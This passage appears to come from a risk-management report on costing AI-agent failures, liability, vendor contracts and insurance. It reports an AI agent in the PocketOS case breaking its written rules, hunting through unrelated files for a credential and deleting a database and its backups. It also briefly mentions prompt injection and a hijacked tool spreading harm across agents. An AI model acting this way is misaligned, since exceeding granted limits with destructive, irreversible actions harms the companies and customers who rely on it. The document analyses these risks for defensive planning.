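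The cost has two parts as well. Primary loss, such as sales missed during an outage, comes directly from the event. Secondary loss comes from how other people react, for example when customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine. Secondary loss is less certain but often larger. The institute also lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. The retailer's figures leave out the last two, which are the hardest to estimate. The board paper should state this, because the omission makes the total too low.

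FAIR analysts can estimate the chance that an attack succeeds by comparing the attacker's skill with the strength of the defences, but this comparison fits AI agents poorly because an agent that deletes a database with a valid credential has no defences to overcome. The FAIR Institute allows analysts to skip the comparison and estimate the chance directly, which is sensible here.

FAIR's inputs are ranges. Management might estimate that an outage would last between 10 and 72 hours, most likely 30, and give similar ranges for recovery costs and the number of events. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges to simulate thousands of years. For each year, the computer first draws the number of destructive events. In most years there are none, and the loss is zero. If there is one, the computer draws an outage length, a recovery cost and an amount of credits. It might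 draw 22 hours, $0.3 million and $0.5 million, which with $0.55 million of lost margin makes a loss of $1.35 million. An analyst can then count how many of the simulated years had losses above any given amount.

*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a paper on measuring the return on AI investments, recommends simulation for AI risks because there is little historical data but experts can still supply ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns each expert's uncertainty into a separate range and draws from all of them, so their disagreement widens the final result. A company can do this on a small scale by asking an engineer, a finance manager and someone from customer service for their ranges before any of them hears the others' answers.

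The shape of each range also affects the result. A range with a long upper end produces more very expensive years than a symmetrical one with the same middle. The Open Group, which publishes FAIR as an open standard, used to have analysts state how confident they were in their most likely value. It now has them express that confidence through their choice of shape, and gives guidance on how to choose. A director doesn't need to know the mathematics to ask whether a different shape would have changed the conclusion.

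### The retailer's figures

Fixed numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow than ranges. The retailer assumes 0.2 destructive events a year. Nine in ten cost $1.75 million, and one in ten also destroys the backups and costs $25 million. Its expected annual loss is:

0.2 × (0.9 × $1.75 million + 0.1 × $25 million) = $0.815 million

The expected annual loss is an average that no single year would match. In a simulation of 10,000 years, about 8,200 would have no loss, about 1,600 would have only ordinary deletions, and about 200 would include the $25 million loss. Those 200 years account for more than 60% of the expected annual loss.

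Suppose the retailer moves its backups to a separate account that the agent's credential can't reach. Engineers estimate that only one deletion in a hundred would then destroy the backups too. The expected annual loss falls by about half, to $0.40 million. The yearly chance of losing $25 million falls from about 2% to 0.2%.

The fall in that chance should matter more to the board. A company with $730 million in sales can absorb $0.8 million a year almost as easily as $0.4 million. But if the retailer's net profit is 4% of sales, it earns about $29 million a year, and a single loss of $25 million would wipe out most of that. It might also put the company in breach of its loan conditions. Moving the backups would cut the chance of such a loss over five years from nearly one in ten to about one in a hundred.

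Suppose the retailer halves the number of destructive events instead of moving the backups, perhaps by requiring a person to approve deletions.

| Situation | Destructive events a year | Expected annual loss | Yearly chance of a $25 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups within the agent's reach | 0.2 | $0.815 million | 2% |
| Same, but half as many events | 0.1 | $0.41 million | 1% |
| Backups out of reach | 0.2 | $0.40 million | 0.2% |
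| Backups within reach, twice as many events | 0.4 | $1.63 million | 4% |
| Backups out of reach, twice as many events | 0.4 | $0.79 million | 0.4% |

Approvals, which halve the number of events, and separate backups reduce the expected annual loss by almost the same amount. But the $25 million loss is five times as likely with approvals as with separate backups. A board that saw only the expected annual loss would probably pick the cheaper control. Separate backups save about $0.42 million a year on average, so they pay for themselves if they cost less than that. They may be worth buying even at a higher price, just as a family pays more for home insurance than fires would cost it on average.

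Doubling the event rate doubles the expected annual loss and roughly doubles the chance of the $25 million loss. A doubled rate is a realistic test because companies tend to give agents more work once they have them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and the index mixes very different kinds of incident. But a retailer that relies on better models for protection could still see its losses rise if it also gives those models four times as much work.

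The bottom row of the table shows that, with its backups out of reach, the retailer could have twice as many events as today with about the same expected annual loss and a fifth of the chance of a $25 million loss.

Management may summarise a simulation by a single bad-year figure, often the loss that only 5% of years exceed. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) uses FAIR to simulate losses from corrupted data that biases a ranking algorithm. After 1,000 draws, the average annual loss is $55,884 and the bad-year loss is $81,589. However, the paper calculates the bad-year loss within a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes. That would be a serious mistake for the retailer, because it would exclude the $25 million loss that happens in 2% of years. Even with every outcome included, that loss is too rare to affect the retailer's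 5% figure, which is $1.75 million both before and after it moves the backups. The figure for the worst 1% of years falls from $25 million to $3.5 million. A board should ask for the 1% figure as well, and for the largest loss in the simulation.

### Checking the tail against earlier failures

Nobody has yet published a full account of what a large company lost to an AI agent's mistake, and PocketOS gave no dollar figure. Older automation failures are the best available check on whether $25 million is plausible, though neither of the two below involved an AI agent.

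Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a trading software failure in August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, the old code began sending orders without keeping track of how many it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so an estimate that focused on penalties would have missed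 nearly all of the cost.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the loss. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff noticed positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to anything that would stop the trading. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send bad orders as well. Because Knight's staff saw the problem early but could not stop it for most of an hour, "time to detection" in the agent register should run until someone can stop the agent.

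Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. A risk manager who took that as the worst case would have underestimated the later loss by a factor of about sixty. A company should therefore base its tail loss on what the system can do before someone stops it, rather than on the worst loss it has caused so far.

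In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed computers around the world. Delta Air Lines (2024) reported that it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days. The outage reduced its revenue by about $380 million, mostly through refunds and compensation, and added $170 million of other costs, mainly for passengers' expenses and crews. Delta saved $50 million on fuel because the planes didn't fly, so the net cost was $500 million. An estimate should use lost margin rather than lost sales because an outage can also reduce some expenses.

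Delta's revenue that quarter was about $159 million a day, so the outage cost it roughly three days' revenue. For the retailer, three days' revenue would be about $6 million, well above the $1.75 million for an ordinary deletion but only a quarter of the $25 million worst case. The gap may be justified, because Delta recovered its systems within days and the retailer's worst case assumes that the order records are gone. But Delta's experience doesn't confirm the $25 million, and management would still have to show how it arrived at that figure.

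In a regulatory filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta announced legal claims against CrowdStrike and Microsoft to recover at least $500 million, but it had to carry the cost in the meantime.

Both cases are famous because they were extreme, so they help estimate how large a loss can be, but not how often one occurs.

### How far to trust the figures

The frequency estimate has almost no data behind it. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on FAIR in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that critics considered its results guesswork even for banks' ordinary cyber risks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which attempts to price insurance for AI agents, uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents to judge how large losses can be, but doesn't treat them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims. Waiting for better data won't fully solve this.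 Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses come from systems that companies have already replaced.

The critics are right about the frequency, and the retailer's estimate of 0.2 events a year could easily be several times too high or too low. The expected annual loss is about $0.2 million if the true rate is one event in twenty years, and about $2 million if it is one in two years. In either case, moving the backups makes the $25 million loss about ten times less likely, so the retailer can know which control to buy first even if it is very unsure of its exposure.

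A board can also assess the worst case without estimating its frequency. *R-BED* recommends at least one stress scenario for any system with authority to act at scale. The scenario describes a severe but plausible event and states its assumptions, but assigns no probability. The board uses it to judge whether the company could withstand the event, which a low expected annual loss does not show. For the retailer, that means asking the finance director where $25 million would come from next month and what the company would tell its lenders.

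The estimates can also look more precise than they are. The average loss of $55,884 in the value-at-risk paper comes from inputs as rough as "between $1,000 and $8,000", and the retailer's $0.815 million is no more exact. A board paper should give the retailer's figure as "somewhere between $0.2 million and $2 million a year". The FAIR Institute suggests stating the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount within the next year, which directors may find easier to use. False precision is a particular danger when the people who want the agent supply the estimates, because they have reason to give narrow ranges, which look competent, and low ones, which help get the project approved. Someone outside the project should set the ranges or at least review them.

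The usual alternative to figures is a heat map, a coloured grid that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* explains why the security team at the Swiss telecom company moved away from heat maps. Among other flaws, it was unclear what "red" or "high" meant, and raters might never have defined what they were rating. A grid can also hide improvement. If its lowest likelihood band is "under 5% a year", the retailer's worst case stays in the same square when its likelihood falls from 2% to 0.2%.

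Directors can challenge a range more easily than a colour, though the range may be just as wrong. If management says that an outage would last 10 to 72 hours, a director can ask when engineers last restored the whole database and how long it took. If they have never tried, the upper end should go up. A director can't correct an "amber" in this way, because it doesn't commit management to a figure. Colours are good enough for sorting a register's forty agents that could do little harm, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to accept the risk of a $25 million loss.

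### Agents that fail together

The estimate so far covers one agent. A company with several agents can add up their expected annual losses, and *R-BED* confirms that this sum is correct whether or not the failures are connected. However, the chance of a very bad year does depend on whether the failures are connected.

Suppose the retailer has five agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss. The total expected annual loss is $0.5 million. If the agents fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them causes a loss in a given year, but the chance that all five do is less than one in 300 million. If they always fail together for the same reason, the expected annual loss is still $0.5 million, but the retailer has a 2% chance of losing $25 million in a given year.

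Real agents fall somewhere in between, and they seem more connected than human staff. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A model update that makes one agent careless with deletions could affect every agent that uses the model on the same day, whereas employees don't all change their behavior overnight. The CrowdStrike outage spread in a similar way, through one supplier's update that reached many companies at once.

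Agents can also pass failures to each other. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent whose output other agents come to rely on without checking. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. At the retailer, the stock agent's wrong counts might lead the pricing agent to discount scarce goods. Each agent would be working as designed, and estimating the loss from each one separately would miss the combined loss.

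A shared cloud account creates the same problem for recovery. If the backups, the monitoring and the agent all depend on one provider, an outage there could disable the agent's safeguards when the company needs them. The estimate that only one deletion in a hundred would destroy the retailer's backups assumes the separate account is fully separate. If the same administrator password opens both accounts, the figure may be closer to the original one in ten.

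*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* mentions statistical extensions of FAIR that model how one event makes another more likely, but most companies lack the data to use them. It is more practical to sort the agent register by model and by cloud provider, find the largest group, and write one stress scenario in which every agent in that group goes wrong or stops on the same day. The cost should include the staff needed to do the agents' work by hand, if the company still employs people who know how.

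## Liability to customers and third parties, and what can be recovered from vendors

The retailer's estimate for an ordinary deletion included nothing for claims or fines, which is reasonable for a 30-hour outage in which the backups survive. They should be included in the $25 million case, in which the maintenance agent also deletes the backups and the retailer can no longer tell who paid for what. Part of that $25 million is money the retailer would owe to others, and its general counsel has to work out who could claim it, which defences would hold, and whether any vendor would have to share the cost.

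### How one deletion leads to different claims

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to bring, because the customer usually doesn't have to show that the retailer was careless. A shopper who paid $80 for a coat can demand the coat or the money, even if the record of the order is lost. Business partners can claim much more. If a clothing brand sells through the retailer's site under a contract that promises 99.9% availability, the retailer is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month and would be in breach within the first hour of an outage. The brand could then claim its lost sales, unless the contract limits it to a fixed sum or a credit.

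A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, but the claimant has more to prove. In California, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Most of the argument would be about whether a reasonable company would have left its backups accessible to an agent. The retailer's own risk estimate could help the claimant, because it shows that separate backups would make the worst case far less likely. If management saw the estimate and did nothing, the claimant's lawyers would want to show it to a jury. Not making the estimate would be no safer, since the claimant could easily argue that failing to assess the risk was also careless. Management should record what it decided about the backups and why.

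Negligence claims are harder to win when the harm is purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. There are exceptions, but a brand that lost only sales would do better to rely on its contract.

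Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental loss or destruction of personal data is a breach even if no outsider sees the data. The regulation requires companies to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident, which the retailer could not do. A European shopper who suffered actual damage could claim compensation. A regulator could fine the retailer up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, for poor security. For the retailer, 2% is $14.6 million, though most fines are far below the maximum.

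By contrast, California's privacy law lets consumers sue over the theft or disclosure of certain unencrypted data, such as an email address with its password, but not over a deletion. The statutory damages were originally $100 to $750 per consumer, and the state has since adjusted them for inflation. At $100 each, a leak affecting half a million customers would cost $50 million, twice the retailer's worst case. An agent that can only read customer records may therefore need its own loss scenario.

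Consumer-law claims depend on what the company told people. If the retailer advertised that order histories were safely backed up, even though one agent could erase both copies, the advertisement was misleading before anything went wrong. If a support agent then tells shoppers their orders are safe while engineers are still looking for a backup, that reassurance is grounds for a second claim.

(The deadlines for telling regulators and investors about the deletion are a separate matter and can be as short as a few days.)

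### Air Canada and its chatbot

A company in this position may be tempted to argue that it is not responsible for what its software did. The best-known early ruling on such an argument is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

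Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a theory often attributed to the airline itself. He called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

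Lawyers cite the case far more often than its weight as a precedent justifies. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a disclaimer would have worked. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won.

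The chatbot in *Moffatt* only gave information. An agent that deletes records or pays refunds uses a credential that the company issued or left where the agent could find it, which makes it even harder for the company to argue that someone else is responsible.

### What AB 316 leaves of the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Because the section covers defendants that "used" AI, it applies to a retailer that only rents its agent.

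The section is short, and half of it protects defendants. They may still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of any other person or entity. For the deleted database, that leaves the retailer several arguments:

- The deletion didn't cause the loss, because the brand's own warehouse was closed that week and it could not have filled any orders.
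- A reasonable company could not have foreseen what the agent did.
- The hosting provider shares the fault, because it stored the backups in the same place as the data.
- The brand's contract caps its claim, or the brand sued too late.

The argument about foreseeability is the hardest to separate from the one California has banned. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a May 2025 analysis of an earlier draft, quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence would remain. The final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so counsel should be wary of commentary based on the earlier draft.

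A defendant probably can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, but it can argue that nobody would have expected an agent to search unrelated files for a credential. That argument has been weaker since April 2026, because after the publicity about PocketOS a company would have trouble persuading a jury that it could not have foreseen such a search.

The change in the law is smaller than some headlines suggest, because the customer still has to prove the claim. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, warned that it risked imposing strict liability, meaning liability without carelessness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not alter the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. But Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes it as a defence that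 some AI developers have attempted.

The retailer can blame a vendor, but doing so may not save it much. Under California's rules on shared fault, an injured person can generally collect all of a financial loss from any defendant whose negligence helped cause it. If a court found the hosting provider 40% at fault, the brand could still collect the full loss from the retailer. The retailer would then have to seek the 40% from the provider, which would invoke the liability cap in its contract.

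### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, seems to take a similar view, though no new law supports it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan), he objected to language that treats agents as people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for results they caused. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a similar account and adds that, according to Ferguson, audit trails had shown supposedly runaway systems doing what someone had told them to do.

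That last claim doesn't fit every case. As Brinsa points out, the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access its token gave it. A company can't assume its logs will show that its agent followed the rules.

Ferguson's conference remarks are not law, and Brinsa is clear that no rule, statute or court holding supports them. One appearance is too little to support Zweifel-Keegan's view that Ferguson's insistence on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reported that Ferguson had told lawmakers in April that the FTC should use its existing powers and not act as an overarching AI regulator. The agency's record also points to a narrower concern. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, an article in a minor outlet, counted at least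 13 FTC cases since September 2024, all about deceptive marketing.

The FTC may be widening its interest. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* on 30 September that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the inquiry reportedly covers their controls on agents. Both companies develop models. For a company that only deploys agents, the more immediate risk is the older kind of case, in which a company told customers it had a safeguard that it didn't have.

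Congress might shift more of the cost to developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts were unsure whether a model's developer or the business using the model would be blamed for an agent's actions. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Until a law like these passes, the retailer should assume that customers will sue it, since it is the company they paid.

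### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including software used online, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Software released before that date stays under the old rules unless a later update substantially changes it.

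The directive gives a business no new way to recover its own loss from an AI vendor, because only natural persons can claim under it. An insurer that has paid a person may take over that person's claim. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not data used for professional purposes. If it had applied to PocketOS, neither the company nor the car-rental firms could have used it to recover the cost of their lost bookings.

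The retailer is more likely to be a defendant under the directive than a claimant. It probably would not be a defendant over the order database, because it uses the maintenance agent internally and doesn't sell it. But suppose it also offers a photo-printing app under its own name, and an agent in the app erases a shopper's family pictures. The retailer would have a manufacturer's liability because its name is on the app, even if another firm wrote the code. The shopper could claim the cost of recovering the pictures, though there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists. National law determines whether the shopper could also claim for distress.

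A company also can't use its terms and conditions to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court will presume the product was defective. A company whose agent keeps no logs could lose a case it might otherwise have won.

### What the vendor's contract leaves

After paying its customers, the retailer will want to recover some of the money. The maintenance agent may run on one company's model, inside a second company's software, and delete data that a third company hosts. Each company has its own contract with the retailer or with one of the others.

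Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard terms for its business customers, cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, even when a claim is below the cap. These limits apply to negligence and product liability claims as well as contract claims, even if the loss was foreseeable.

The retailer's claim might fail before a court or arbitrator considered the cap. Anthropic provides the service "as is", does not promise error-free outputs, and leaves the customer to judge where human review is appropriate. It makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, as OpenAI did in a services agreement in use in mid-2025. If an agent deletes a database while logged in to the retailer's account, it is hard to identify a promise the model developer has broken.

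A vendor's indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal claims, offers limited protection. Anthropic will defend customers against claims that its service or outputs infringe intellectual property, but this would not cover a shopper's claim over a missing coat. The customer must also defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customer provided, or to use that breaks some of Anthropic's rules. The cap does not apply to either side's indemnity. If shoppers sued Anthropic over personal data that the retailer had given the agent, the retailer might have to pay for Anthropic's lawyers as well as its own.

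A fair argument for these terms is that a model developer can't see how each customer stores its backups and can't price that risk into a fee of a few cents per request, whereas the retailer can move its backups next week. The argument is weaker when the loss comes from something only the vendor controls, such as a faulty model update.

Under California law, a company also cannot contract out of liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury. Gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, may also defeat a liability cap. CrowdStrike's lawyers responded to Delta's $500 million claim by saying the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to proceed with a gross negligence claim. An ordinary mistake by an agent would not give the retailer grounds for such a claim.

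### The cap and the $25 million loss

If the retailer pays its AI vendor $300,000 a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the retailer could recover at most 1.2% of the $25 million loss from the vendor. The retailer and any insurer would bear the remaining $24.7 million.

Recovering even the $0.3 million is doubtful, because the exclusions remove much of the loss before the cap applies. The $8.4 million of lost margin counts as lost profit. The vendor would describe the cost of rebuilding the order records as lost data, and the compensation to shoppers as an indirect loss.

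Many companies negotiate only the cap, so the table compares the effects of raising the cap and narrowing the exclusions. It assumes that the retailer can prove the vendor broke the contract.

| Vendor contract | Recovery from the ordinary deletion ($1.75 million) | Recovery from the worst case ($25 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, no recovery of lost data or profit | $0 to $0.3 million | $0 to $0.3 million |
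| Five years' fees, same exclusions | $0 to $1 million | $0 to $1.5 million |
| Five years' fees, with data recovery and customer compensation covered | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| $5 million, with data recovery and customer compensation covered | $1 million | $5 million |

The retailer might still recover nothing if the contract only raises the cap. Once the contract also covers data recovery and customer compensation, the vendor pays more than half the cost of an ordinary deletion. In the worst case, even the $5 million cap, which few vendors would offer a customer of this size, leaves the retailer with $20 million in losses. Moving the backups would protect the retailer better, and it can do that without anyone else's agreement.

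### Clauses worth negotiating

Some of these requests cost the vendor money and others cost it almost nothing. In rough order of value to the retailer, they are:

- **Recoverable losses.** The contract should list data restoration, customer notices and customer compensation as direct losses, so that the exclusions don't remove them.
- **A separate, higher cap** for lost data and security failures, as a fixed sum rather than a multiple of fees. A fee-based cap is lowest in the first months of a contract, when the company has paid little and knows the agent least.
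- **A wider indemnity** that covers customers' claims when the vendor's own security failure or faulty update caused the harm.
- **A limit on the customer's indemnity**, which has no ceiling in terms like Anthropic's.
- **Records and cooperation.** The vendor keeps logs of the agent's activity for a stated period and hands them over within days of an incident.
- **Warning of changes**, both to the model and to the contract. Anthropic can change its standard terms 30 days after posting the new version, so a company should make sure that an update can't undo what it negotiated.
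- **Proof of insurance**, if the vendor is small.

The retailer has little bargaining power with a model developer. It is one of many customers, its $0.3 million a year is a small sum to the developer, and three developers supply most of the market. It will probably have to accept the standard terms, perhaps with a concession on records or warnings. A large bank that spends a hundred times as much can expect to negotiate its contract, especially if its regulator requires certain clauses.

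The firm that builds the agent software is a better target for these requests. It may be competing for the contract, and the retailer may be among its bigger customers. It also makes more of the choices that decide whether a deletion happens, such as whether the agent asks for approval. But a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't honour a $5 million promise, which is why the list includes proof of insurance. Hosting providers seldom raise their liability caps much for a customer this small, but they may be able to switch on a delay before deletions or store backups in a separate account, and either is worth more to the retailer than a higher cap. Counsel should make all of these requests before the company signs or renews, because a threat to leave is no longer convincing once the agent is part of daily operations.

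The retailer has the most control over the contracts it writes itself. Its terms for the brands that sell on its site can cap their claims and exclude lost sales, as its vendors' terms do to it. It has less freedom to limit shoppers' claims, because consumer law overrides many such clauses. If an older agreement with a large brand has no cap, renegotiating it to add one could save the retailer more than it is likely to recover from its AI vendor.

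## Which insurance policies pay

The retailer can recover at most $0.3 million of a $25 million loss from its AI vendor, so its insurance mostly determines who bears the rest. It probably holds several policies, each for a different kind of loss, and possibly none of them covers an agent's mistake. In September 2026 AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, published a report with the security firm S-RM that described four kinds of AI loss, such as a data breach and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, noted that AXA XL expected each to involve different policies but did not name them.

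### What each policy covers

Some policies pay for a company's own losses, such as missed sales, and others pay what the company owes to other people. The $25 million includes both, so no single policy is certain to cover all of it.

| Policy | What it is for | The retailer's deleted database and backups |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks and data breaches, including lost income, restoration, investigation and legal costs | The best candidate, if the wording doesn't require an attacker |
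| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' claims over mistakes in technology services the company sells | Perhaps the claims of brands that sell through the site, but not the retailer's own lost sales |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation in advertising | Very little, because standard forms don't treat data as tangible property |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Nothing, because nobody stole anything |
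| Property | Physical damage, and income lost because of it | Usually nothing, because the hardware still works |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against the people who run the company | Lawsuits over the board's conduct, but not the outage |

Some lawyers are more hopeful about property insurance. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* suggests that cyber or property policies might cover lost income when an AI logistics platform fails. Before relying on its property policy for such a loss, a company should check whether the policy requires physical damage.

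Crime insurance would matter more if an impostor tricked the refund agent into sending money. These policies often cover payments made on a fraudulent instruction, but insurers wrote them for cases where someone fools an employee. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction".

### Why valid credentials cause trouble

A policy's trigger is the event that must happen before the insurer pays. In cyber insurance it is often a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", according to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), and the definitions vary widely between policies. In the retailer's worst case, the maintenance agent logs in with a credential the company issued and uses a permission the company granted, so there is no intruder or failed security control, and there may be no unauthorised access.

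Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents, but that cases without a conventional attacker were harder. The Reuters report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), adds that when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may not consider it a cyber event. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses PocketOS as its example of a loss with no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger coverage.

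The retailer can't argue that its maintenance agent's access was unauthorised, because it gave the agent that access on purpose. PocketOS might have had a better argument, because nobody gave its agent the token that deleted the database. A lawyer could say the access was unauthorised even though the token was valid. The insurer could answer that a company's own software can't break into the company's own account.

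Whether a policy pays therefore depends heavily on what caused the loss. If an outsider steals the agent's credential and deletes the database, the retailer has an ordinary cyber claim. In a prompt injection, the attacker never logs in, and the retailer needs to know whether its policy covers this. A mistake by the agent, with no attacker involved, is the hardest to claim for.

The retailer's best hope of being paid for a plain mistake may be "system failure" cover, which some cyber policies include for unplanned outages that nobody caused maliciously. Morgan Lewis cites a finding by Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, that losses from human error and flawed software are becoming more significant. But an insurer could still object that the database carried out a valid command and so didn't fail. Settling this before the policy starts is much better than settling it after a deletion.

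### The new exclusions

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so policyholders could argue that AI losses were covered. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes their scope.

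| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from general liability policies |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, from general liability policies |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from policies covering products and completed work |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-learning model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including code. Most agents run on such models, so an insurer could apply the exclusions even when the agent's job is to delete files. The exclusions change little for the retailer's database, since general liability insurance would seldom have paid for lost data. They would matter if the retailer's support agent gave a shopper dangerous advice about a cleaning product, or if a marketing agent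 copied a rival's slogan.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", so an insurer could refuse a claim even if only a vendor or a fraudster had used AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also extends to the company's AI policies and procedures, and to any breach of a legal duty over the use of AI. If shareholders sued the retailer's directors for failing to oversee the maintenance agent, a D&O insurer with this wording would have strong grounds to refuse the claim.

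*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market, includes a similar specimen. It excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, such as Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, and claims over what a company has told others about its AI risks.

Jones Day points out that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favour. But an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal said in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the AI exclusions. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on a court ruling in its favour.

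It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reported in November that more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, but that not all had implemented them. US insurers generally have to file an exclusion with state regulators before using it, and the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that they often file broader wording than they intend to use at first. Several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed.

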